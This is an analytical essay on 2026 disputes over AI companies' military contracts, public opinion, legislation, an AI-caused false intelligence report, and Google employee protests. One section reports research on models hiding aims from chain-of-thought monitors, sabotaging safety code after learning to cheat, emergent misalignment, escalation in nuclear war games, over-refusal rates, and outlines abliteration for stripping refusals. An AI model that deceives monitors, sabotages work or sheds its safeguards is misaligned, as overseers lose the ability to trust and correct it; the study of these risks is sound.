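Later surveys covered related questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late March that Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets by 51 per cent to 36, but were almost evenly split on using it in surveillance for security, with 45 per cent in favour and 44 against. Anthropic's terms allowed AI to select targets as long as a human approved them, so the public was stricter than the company on this point. In July, YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military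 spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents didn't trust AI to make ethical decisions. In December, *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reported that 41 per cent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the military, down from 70 per cent in 2018.

These figures are only a partial answer to Luckey. They show that many voters didn't think it was undemocratic for a supplier to refuse. But a government doesn't lose its authority whenever a poll shows that voters disagree with it, and Wiblin would presumably not have told Anthropic to give in if the percentages had been reversed.

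### Neither the company nor the Pentagon alone

Fairness-focused critics mostly side with neither Amodei nor Hegseth. Heidy Khlaaf thinks the state should decide on guardrails in war, but not the Pentagon alone. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, discusses who gets to set the rules and warns that punishing a company for its limits signals to the rest of the industry that "responsibility is a liability". It expects other governments to supply the missing rules, and names the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced models. Neither law would have settled this dispute, because the European act exempts systems used only for military purposes and the Californian one mainly requires developers to disclose their safety practices.

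Scott Rutter, a retired lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, makes the most detailed proposal in Small Wars Journal's *Selective Virtue* (2026). He argues that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", a phrase he takes from legal scholars, in which procurement officers and company executives bargain in private over rules that ought to come from statutes and treaties. He accuses Anthropic of practising risk management "dressed as moral philosophy", but he also opposes letting the Pentagon dictate terms unchecked.

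He proposes a permanent independent panel of AI companies' technologists and ethicists, senior commanders, members of Congress, legal experts, civil liberties advocates and representatives of allied countries. It would set binding standards for:

- the least human control that a system needs before it can authorise lethal force;
- the conditions under which AI may help with surveillance at home;
- audits before any system goes into combat;
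- help for workers who lose their jobs to AI that the government has paid for.

The last item seems out of place among rules for war, and it would probably make the panel harder to create. The first three are close to what both critics and safety researchers have asked for. Khlaaf and West's failure rates would also fit into an audit before combat, since an auditor needs a number to test against.

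However, the panel would let suppliers and generals help write the rules that bind them, and nobody on it would speak for the people its standards affect most, those who live where the army operates. Luckey could also object that voters didn't choose the panel any more than they chose Amodei. Rutter's best answer is his demand that the limits become law, so Congress would still have to decide.

### Congress

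Amodei and Thompson are opponents in this debate, but their views on surveillance are close. Amodei complained that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Thompson agrees that this is a serious problem. He argues that many old protections depended on surveillance being slow and laborious, and that AI removes that obstacle. He told TBPN that he would like Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance and Anthropic to sell to the government.

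Thompson and Anthropic disagree about what a company should do until Congress acts. Thompson thinks it should sell within existing law and lobby for better laws, because otherwise an unelected executive sets the limits. Anthropic refused to allow the two uses in the meantime. Thompson's approach is easier to defend when a legislature is likely to act soon, but he admitted he understood why people doubted it would.

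In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The Senate never voted on it. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would write limits close to Anthropic's into law and keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Such efforts had stalled by April. Their supporters' main hope was the annual defence bill, which Congress was still debating in early December.

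Unlike a supplier's contract, a statute would bind every company's models and outlast a defence secretary, and Congress could attach inspections to it. It would also fully answer Luckey's objection. But a law modelled on Anthropic's terms would have the same gap for people abroad, and few American voters are likely to punish members of Congress for leaving it open.

### Agreements between countries

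American limits on weapons may not last if other countries have none. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup survey in which 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion changed when respondents imagined another country building them. A politician who voted for a ban would have to expect the same change if another country built such weapons.

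Campaigners tried to deal with this by launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026, and more than 200 prominent people backed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The appeal left the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers suggested several, such as bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on mass surveillance. The suggested surveillance ban isn't limited to a country's own citizens, so it would cover the people Anthropic's contract left out. By early December governments had not reached such an agreement.

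Thompson would doubt that an international agreement could work. He calls international law "fake" because nobody stands above states to enforce it. That is too sweeping, since states often keep agreements that suit them as long as they can see the other side doing the same. Compliance is hard to see with military AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a human's approval, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

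The United States and China have nevertheless made some cautious statements. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

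If Bessent's version is accurate, it covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement but requires very little of the humans. An officer who quickly approves twenty names is involved in all twenty decisions, even if he has read only the model's summaries.

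## Does military use make misaligned AI more dangerous?

An officer who approves twenty names after reading only a model's summaries is trusting the model to read the messages correctly and not to steer him. Critics doubt that it reads well enough, and see it as an unreliable tool that people believe because it writes fluently. Safety researchers also doubt that its summaries will always be honest, because a capable model might pursue its own goals and hide this from its users.

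These fears call for different evidence. To measure how unreliable the model is, somebody could compare its lists with what the unit later learned about the people on them, and count how often officers struck out a wrong name, without knowing why the model made each mistake. To look for a hidden aim, they would mainly need to know the reasons for the mistakes. If the model listed the plumber because he mentioned pipes, it should make the same mistake about other plumbers. But if it mostly listed people who wanted to replace it, or read messages accurately only when it seemed to be taking a test, unreliability would be a poor explanation. To see such a pattern, testers would have to repeat the same request many times with small changes.

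As AI models become more accurate, critics have fewer errors to worry about, although officers may check the models' output less as they come to rely on it. Safety researchers have more to worry about, because a more capable model could be better at deceiving people.

### The Chinese ship

A clear case of over-trust became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had warned American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

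According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. The military called off the operation only after officials looked at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

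The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at the command, rather than officials, with discovering the problem. In both accounts, someone caught the error very late, by going back to the evidence.

The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. A careful reader might want to check a claim in a chat window because it visibly comes from a chatbot, but the same claim formatted as an intelligence report looks as if a trained person has already weighed the sources. According to Schuler, CNN also found that the military and the intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI output.

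None of the limits in the AI companies' contracts would have helped. The analyst wasn't watching Americans, and humans made every decision about the ship. A model that refused to work on weapons could still have answered a question about cargo.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, used the incident to argue against talk of rogue AI. That month, people in the industry were debating whether their technology would kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent. Biddle complained that nobody could explain clearly how a language model would do it, while a real route to catastrophe had just opened "under direct human supervision". He compared the AI agents that had recently broken into other companies' networks to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it. On this view, the agents were dangerous machines that had malfunctioned, and people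 were wrong to see malice in them.

He is right that the ship was a more concrete danger than most stories about rogue AI. But he holds his own scenario to a lower standard when he writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China to retaliate, and the two countries to escalate to all-out nuclear war. These steps are about as speculative as the bioweapons and mass hacking he finds vague.

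The fear of rogue AI also doesn't depend on malice. Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine would harm people only to make more paperclips. Unlike a missile that veers off course, an agent that breaks into another company's servers to finish a task is still pursuing its goal. People can fear both a loss of control and officers who approve whatever an AI suggests, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do.

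Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make a similar case with less scorn. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security. They argue that existing AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so a few persuasive but mistaken summaries could mislead the one person making the decision.

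Keeping humans in charge of the launch order would not prevent this. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the non-binding consensus on human control, but warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in what they know. It says nuclear states should examine conventional weapons platforms, sensors and intelligence as well as the nuclear command system. The ship illustrates the problem, because the mistake came from one analyst's chatbot.

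### Reading what the model writes to itself

The monitoring argument is the strongest link between classified networks and the fear that a model might have its own goals. Alex Turner, whose draft audit framework Google left out of its Pentagon contract, made the argument in July 2026.

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model that planned to deceive its users wouldn't announce the plan in its answer, but might reveal it in its chain of thought. A developer's case that a model is safe may therefore rest partly on people or software checking this text for signs of deception. On a classified network, the developer normally can't read the text, and Turner expected that by default the military wouldn't have staff trained to check it.

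Such a network would also be a favorable place for a model to try to escape control, because it would work close to powerful decision-makers and important infrastructure while fewer qualified people watched it. Turner concluded that the model would need less of an advantage over humans to do enormous harm there than elsewhere.

Schuler notes that Anthropic had recently stopped an Iran-linked user of its commercial services who was building a tool with Claude to track American naval forces. But on a classified network, the company wouldn't know if somebody gave Claude the same instructions, or if the model began doing such work unprompted.

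Several other steps in the argument are inferences. Turner was partly guessing about how Google's model would connect to the military's computers, and the lack of people trained to read the model's reasoning is a prediction. Claude Gov's risk scores provide some monitoring, and OpenAI says its cleared staff do too, though a score is not the same as a trained person reading the model's reasoning. Turner also hoped that the military would develop this expertise with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

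The largest assumption is that a model on such a network would have harmful aims to hide. No public evidence shows that any such model has had them, but this is only mildly reassuring because most of the evidence would be in secret logs.

It is also uncertain how much a reader could learn from the chain of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that contained a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These models are old, and a model may find it harder to carry out a complicated plot without writing down its reasoning than to use a hint without mentioning it. But if the reasoning is often incomplete, the military loses less by not reading it, and the developer's safety case is weaker on every network.

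### Training a model to refuse less

Another risk comes from the Pentagon's wish for "minimal refusal rates," because a model that learns to drop its caution about military questions might drop it about other subjects too.

Military users have reason to complain about refusals. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions that soldiers often ask and that a model might consider unsafe. They then tested 31 public models on these questions. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2 per cent. Newer models have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how widely suppliers differed.

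FitzGerald and his colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. One of the company's models, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with extra training on military material, answered only 3 per cent of the questions, the same share as the original. The extra training had not made it more likely to discuss military subjects.

They then removed refusals with a method called abliteration. It starts by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model and comparing the average pattern of activity inside it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. The researchers then altered the model's weights so that its layers contributed less in that direction. An automatic search over 10,000 trials produced versions with weaker and stronger edits, including these three:

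| Strength of the edit | Veterans' questions answered | General harmful prompts refused | Change in military test scores | Change in TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely any | 3.3% | 95% | −0.3% | +1.0% |
| Moderate | 69.5% | 57% | −2.0% | −13.0% |
| Strong | 93.1% | 10% | −14.3% | −17.3% |

The harmful prompts in the third column were general, not military. The model that answered nearly all the soldiers' questions also stopped refusing most of these prompts, so this edit did spread beyond military work, as expected for an edit guided by general prompts. A buyer who uses this shortcut therefore gets a model that is less cautious about nearly everything. FitzGerald and colleagues say military models should keep many other safety behaviours, such as those concerning deceptive content and unlawful impersonation, but their method isn't selective enough to keep them.

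TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions about subjects like health and law. Its score fell much further than the military average under the moderate edit, while grade-school arithmetic hardly changed at any strength. This supports the critics, since an army could end up with a model that answers more questions and is wrong more often. The results are weak evidence about hidden aims. When the researchers read the failures on their tests, they found more faulty reasoning but no particular pattern.

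The paper concludes that developers should train military models from the start without examples that teach refusal. The company behind it builds such models and could benefit from this conclusion. The benchmark contains only legitimate questions, so a model that answered all of them would get a perfect score even though it might answer an unlawful request just as readily.

The main reason to fear wider damage is research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplied insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these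 questions.

The researchers' comparisons matter more for military training than the 20 per cent figure does. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost vanished, even though the code was the same. And a model that the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests mostly complied and rarely gave the hostile answers.

Answering a soldier's question about ambushes looks more like helping with the security class than like sabotaging a user's code, because the soldier has a legitimate purpose and the model isn't betraying him. So training a model to refuse less won't necessarily make it hostile, and how the training examples present the request may matter a great deal.

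Training a targeting model on which names officers approve looks riskier. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in other settings. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had taught it to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks prevented most of this spread. A model that learns to produce names officers will approve, whether or not the people are fighters, would be cheating in much the same way.

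None of the three experiments directly tests whether military training causes emergent misalignment. Betley's and MacDiarmid's teams worked with code rather than military data, and FitzGerald's team didn't check whether their edited models behaved badly in other ways. Researchers could test this by asking a military model Betley's questions, along with new ones that include unlawful orders, before and after training it to refuse less.

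### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied the danger by putting models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind at the critics' FAccT conference in 2024. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a basic version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each game, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 turns. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

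All five models in the experiment escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some built up arms against each other. They rarely launched nuclear attacks. The base version of GPT-4, which had neither safety training nor ordinary training in following instructions, was the most violent. Safety training might restrain a model in a crisis, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of instruction training.

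In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one meant for the battlefield) in 20 of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to give in or withdraw.

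Newspapers gave the result a lot of attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) defends a New York Post headline that called the models more willing to start a nuclear war than humans, although it argues that people worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons. The headline goes further than the experiment, because Payne's models played against other models, with no human players in the same games for comparison.

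*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, objects to how Payne's game handled accidents. Payne sometimes made a move more violent than the model had chosen, and told only that model. He wanted to see whether the models could explain an accident to an opponent, as leaders had to during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The critique points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, and happened only after the game had reached its nuclear levels. They can't explain why the models escalated to those levels, but they do make the worst outcomes poor evidence of what the models chose.

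Even with better rules, such games couldn't show that a model has aims of its own. Researchers tell it to lead a nuclear power in a crisis, so it may be imitating leaders in films and novels. It may also be responding to signs that the crisis is simulated. The games don't measure over-trust either, because no officer has to decide whether to believe the model's advice. To study that, researchers would have to give the same crisis to teams of officials with and without an AI adviser, and plant some errors in the advice.

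Payne also mentions experiments with human participants in which Schwartz and Horowitz found that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because it leaves people less control. This finding may matter more for how governments behave, because leaders who believe it have a reason to weaken human control, even if they trust neither the machine nor its maker.

### Which safeguards answer both fears?

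Some precautions would help whether a model is careless or deceitful, while others deal mainly with one of the two:

| Safeguard | Unreliable model that people trust too much | Model with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff read the logs and rerun suspicious requests | Helps | Helps |
| Analysts can switch the model off and do the work without it | Helps | Helps, if they act in time |
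| A second analyst checks each important claim against the evidence | Helps | Helps only with claims somebody checks |
| The supplier has to meet a maximum failure rate | Helps | Fails if the model behaves differently in tests |
| Trained staff read the model's chain of thought | Helps a little | Helps if the reasoning is honest |
| The model can't send messages, run code or change other systems | Helps little | Helps |

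The second analyst would probably have stopped the false report about the ship before anyone prepared to board. The same check would be less useful against a model that misled people by leaving things out, because there would be no false claim to look up. Limiting the model's access to other systems would make sabotage harder, but it wouldn't have stopped the false report, since a human asked the question and circulated the answer.

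An officer who has to approve each result also needs access to the original messages, time to review them, and the authority to say no.

The Pentagon would also need many more people who can do this work, and it was short of them before language models arrived. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying one target was a school. Jack Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

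## Have employee protests and resignations changed anything?

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018, and some of its staff have tried to repeat that success since. They have objected to work for the Israeli and US militaries. They lost their biggest fight in April 2026, when Google accepted the kind of terms Anthropic had refused two months earlier.

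### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud computing to its public bodies. Google has said the work isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) cites training materials that The Intercept obtained in 2022. The materials showed that Israeli departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's AI tools to detect faces, track objects and guess at people's feelings.

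The Nimbus contract bars Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to a particular government body. The Maven protesters faced no such obstacle, because Google could let that eighteen-month contract expire. Dropping the Israeli defence ministry would breach the Nimbus contract, even if every Google executive agreed with the protesters.

In April 2024, the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid organised sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 employees the next day, and the group later said about 50 had been fired in total. The DeepMind staff who wrote to management a month later kept their jobs, as far as anyone has reported.

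### A plan for binding limits

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, began his own campaign in January 2026. Department of Homeland Security officers had shot and killed two people that month, and Google sold cloud services to the parts of the department involved. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes how he widened his aim once the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use".

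Turner doubted that ordinary protest would work. He thought Google wouldn't care if a hundred engineers like him quit, but would care a great deal about losing one of the few people it couldn't replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Dean had also written in a public post, quoted by Firstpost, that mass surveillance "has a chilling effect on freedom of expression".

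Turner wrote the private letter that Google's AI staff sent Dean in late February. According to press reports, it had more than 100 signatures; Turner counts about 250. The letter's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, as Anthropic's red line did. Turner later regretted this and thought he had conceded too much before any negotiation.

In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which no other Google executive did. Turner, who had asked him to sign, then spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of "any lawful use". Its main provisions were these:

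- The contract would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allow uses such as missile defence. Auditors would check compliance in ways that respected military secrecy.
- A review body with seven seats would advise Google's leaders on contracts. The chief scientist would choose its members, two of them from the cloud division, and it could delay a deal by ten days at most.
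- If the leaders overruled the body, a yearly report would tell all of Google's AI staff.
- Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found and not yet resolved.

Google had removed its 2018 list of forbidden uses in a blog post, and Turner wanted the last two provisions to make the next set of limits harder to remove quietly. The framework also gave foreigners more protection than his petition had.

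Turner brought the framework to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean head the review body. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the framework directly to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to junior colleagues, who liked it but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

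The framework depended on the chief scientist, who would appoint the contract reviewers. That weakness became obvious later, when Dean left Google in August. If the company had adopted the plan, Dean's successor would have inherited that power, and the plan could not guarantee that the successor would care as much.

Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would probably have rejected his terms. He thought Google could then have walked away, and that if it had shown independence earlier, it might have been able to form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework was therefore useful mainly as a way for Google to refuse, and only its leaders could decide to refuse.

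### The poll that the association did not hold

Turner also sought help outside Google. On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade. Turner, who had once worked in Russell's laboratory, asked him for a public statement.

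According to Turner, Russell agreed on stage to push the association to support AI companies against government coercion, and promised to poll its members. Russell called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket", and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in support of a statement. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, encouraged people to join so they could take part. He told Turner that Russell would sign for the association if two-thirds of the members agreed, and otherwise in his own name. Turner paid the $75 membership fee, but the association held no poll and made no statement. It refunded the fee when he asked.

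This is only Turner's side of the story, and he had lost the argument. Russell had said he would make a statement before the deadline only if he had time. Two days is very little time for a young organisation to consult its members about a fight with the US government. Nitzberg gave Turner several reasons for staying silent, including that Anthropic had by then announced it would stand firm.

These reasons could explain a delay, but not why the association dropped the matter. Anthropic's lawsuit went on for months, and Google didn't sign until late April, so the association could still have held its poll in March, in time to influence Google. Turner says he also asked Nitzberg for private introductions to people at Google, which would have taken the association little effort, and got no reply.

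Turner criticises two other famous scientists for their silence. Yoshua Bengio's office told him, without giving a reason, that it would not make a statement. The case against Geoffrey Hinton is weaker, since Turner hoped to reach him through the others and doesn't report that anyone passed on the request. Hinton had also criticised Google's change of policy in 2025. But a statement in February would have been much riskier to sign than the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell, Bengio and Hinton had all signed five months earlier. The Global Call asked governments in general to agree on limits, while the statement would have opposed one powerful government over one contract.

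### The April letter

In late April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the Pentagon from using the company's AI for classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). This request went well beyond the two limits that staff had asked for in February. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the employees as saying that the only way to avoid association with serious harm was "to reject any classified workloads".

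The great advantage of a blanket refusal over a red line is that employees can tell whether their company is keeping to it. Once a model is on a secret network, they can't tell whether the company is keeping to a red line. But the demand for a blanket refusal would have excluded missile defence and other uses that many employees might have accepted. Turner signed even though he thought it was the wrong line, because he preferred it to having none.

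News that Google had signed came out within about a day of the letter. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says the company never announced it internally. According to a May report in Fortune (2026), he posted on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent it.

Google was one of the eight companies on the Pentagon's 1 May list (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The others included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker Nvidia (Carroll, *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, 2026). If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had seven suppliers.

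Whether a protest succeeds depends on its goal. An employee who doesn't want to be complicit succeeds if her own company stops, even if another company replaces it. Someone who wants to restrain the army achieves little unless the other suppliers also refuse. Even the successful protest against Maven achieved only the first goal, because the programme continued without Google and Palantir took over much of the work.

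The change in technology has also reduced employees' leverage. Maven needed engineers to build software for drone footage, so refusing to build it could slow the project down. The Pentagon now buys versions of a model that thousands of people develop for all customers. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading long documents also improves it for an intelligence unit, even if she never works on a military project.

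### Two researchers who left

Turner left Google on 9 June and did not join another AI company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts Liguori, who objected to what Google was already doing, with the AI researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

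Breese had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. While on maternity leave, she followed the war in Gaza and came to see her employer as complicit in what she calls a genocide. She says that when she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team, which looked for beneficial uses of AI, asking how it could ignore Nimbus, and that a senior manager refused to let the team discuss the contract at a meeting. She also says that news articles she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide", for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". She signed the April letter and stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday until she resigned.

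The two researchers' reasons overlap more than Biddle's contrast suggests. Turner belongs to the safety field and feared rogue AI on secret networks, but he began his campaign because of killings by American officers, and he wrote mostly about broken promises and weapons without human control. Liguori's main concern was people under bombardment, but her resignation letter also condemned "racing to deploy agentic AI", a complaint many safety researchers share. Both tried for months to change the company from inside, and both decided they could no longer trust its leaders' assurances.

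Turner and Liguori would probably have disagreed about a compromise. Turner thinks he might have stayed a few months longer if Google had got the Pentagon to agree to his terms. Those terms would not have affected Nimbus, so Liguori would still have had a strong reason to leave. She also told Biddle that she didn't want to work for a company that would help kill people, which Google could still do under a contract that kept a human in control of strikes.

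Few others have resigned publicly. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android security, had found leaving "unavoidable". At the time, Turner knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. A second DeepMind researcher resigned over military work in October, and the BBC reported that more staff had left or were preparing to leave. At least a dozen people had resigned over Maven, a much smaller contract.

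### The seat at the table

Many people who dislike such contracts stay, and they make the serious argument that if everyone with scruples leaves, the people without them will make the decisions. Hassabis has applied this reasoning to his own career. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he first wanted safety arrangements that were "trustless", meaning that they wouldn't depend on anybody's good character. He later focused on building trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

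He changed his mind after Google refused to let DeepMind become more independent. He also came to doubt that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. DeepMind's ethics board met only once, which gives that doubt some support. Turner answers that an executive involved in the decisions would face the same crisis with company shares and friendships at stake, and nobody outside could see what he did.

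Google's contract is the best available test of the argument, and its outcome was poor. Insiders may have helped get some limits into it, but probably not binding ones. A defender can say the terms would have been worse without Hassabis and Dean. Turner concedes this is possible, though he thinks Google's terms were already close to the worst he had imagined. OpenAI's contract is a more useful comparison because it contains some binding clauses, which suggests the Pentagon would have accepted firmer wording from Google if the company had insisted.

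Turner goes further and guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because if he had, the deal would contain something binding. That inference is shaky, because Dean may have made the threat and found that Pichai was willing to lose him. The lack of binding terms shows only that whatever Dean did was not enough to get them.

Google's AI leadership has since changed. On 6 August, Fortune (2026) reported that Dean was leaving after 27 years and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was taking over the laboratory's daily operations from Hassabis. Hassabis planned to spend more time on drug discovery. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported that some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further loss of the laboratory's independence.

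Dean left to start a company that will automate scientific experiments, and three other leading Google researchers joined him. No public evidence ties his departure to the Pentagon contract, though some people suspected a connection and Turner praised him for honouring his pledge. If he did leave because of the contract, he left more than three months after Google signed it, too late to use his resignation to stop it.

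Insiders did better at Anthropic, where the people who objected to the Pentagon's terms ran the company, so Dario Amodei didn't have to persuade a superior. Insiders have much less influence when they can be outvoted and have decided in advance not to leave.

### What the protests did achieve

The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. A former official said the employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic had revived the worry that Google might back out again. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting Google's business eight years later. Turner, who had recruited nearly half of the DeepMind signers, reasonably claims some credit for the officials' hesitation.

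That hesitation lasted at most about six weeks. It may have hurt the protesters, since a company with a reputation for backing out has a reason to offer its customer easier terms. Nobody has shown that Google's executives reasoned this way, but the contract they signed would fit that reasoning.

Google also stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. This is the best evidence that people inside the company can still block a project. A reviewer can judge a drone project because its purpose is clear from the start, but can't judge a model supplied for "any lawful use" in the same way, because the Pentagon doesn't have to say how it will use the model.

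Liguori won a clearer victory over DeepMind's British employment contracts, which barred staff from disparaging the company for life. She broke that rule by speaking publicly, and other researchers protested that it could also stop people from warning about AI's dangers. On 5 November, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would drop the restriction for new employees but leave existing contracts unchanged. According to Breese, an executive then told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

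A promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it, but former employees can now speak with less fear of a lawsuit. That helps critics and safety researchers equally. It may also matter more in the long run than another petition signature, because most of what outsiders know about Google's internal argument comes from people who left.

### A union at DeepMind

Some of the London staff are now trying to get power that doesn't depend on an executive's sympathy. In early May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would let the union bargain for everyone in the office. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists what they want:

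- an end to the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI;
- the return of the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

The union has also talked about "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Strikes suit general-purpose models better than the right to refuse a project, because staff would withhold the work that every customer depends on.

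The union CWU said in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that management had rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but would continue discussions through Acas, Britain's public mediation service. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article in a newsletter from an agency that campaigns for workers, reported that by 1 December a ballot of about 1,200 employees was approaching. Steinhorn's sources said management was now arguing that a union could negotiate holiday pay and hours but not which contracts the company takes.

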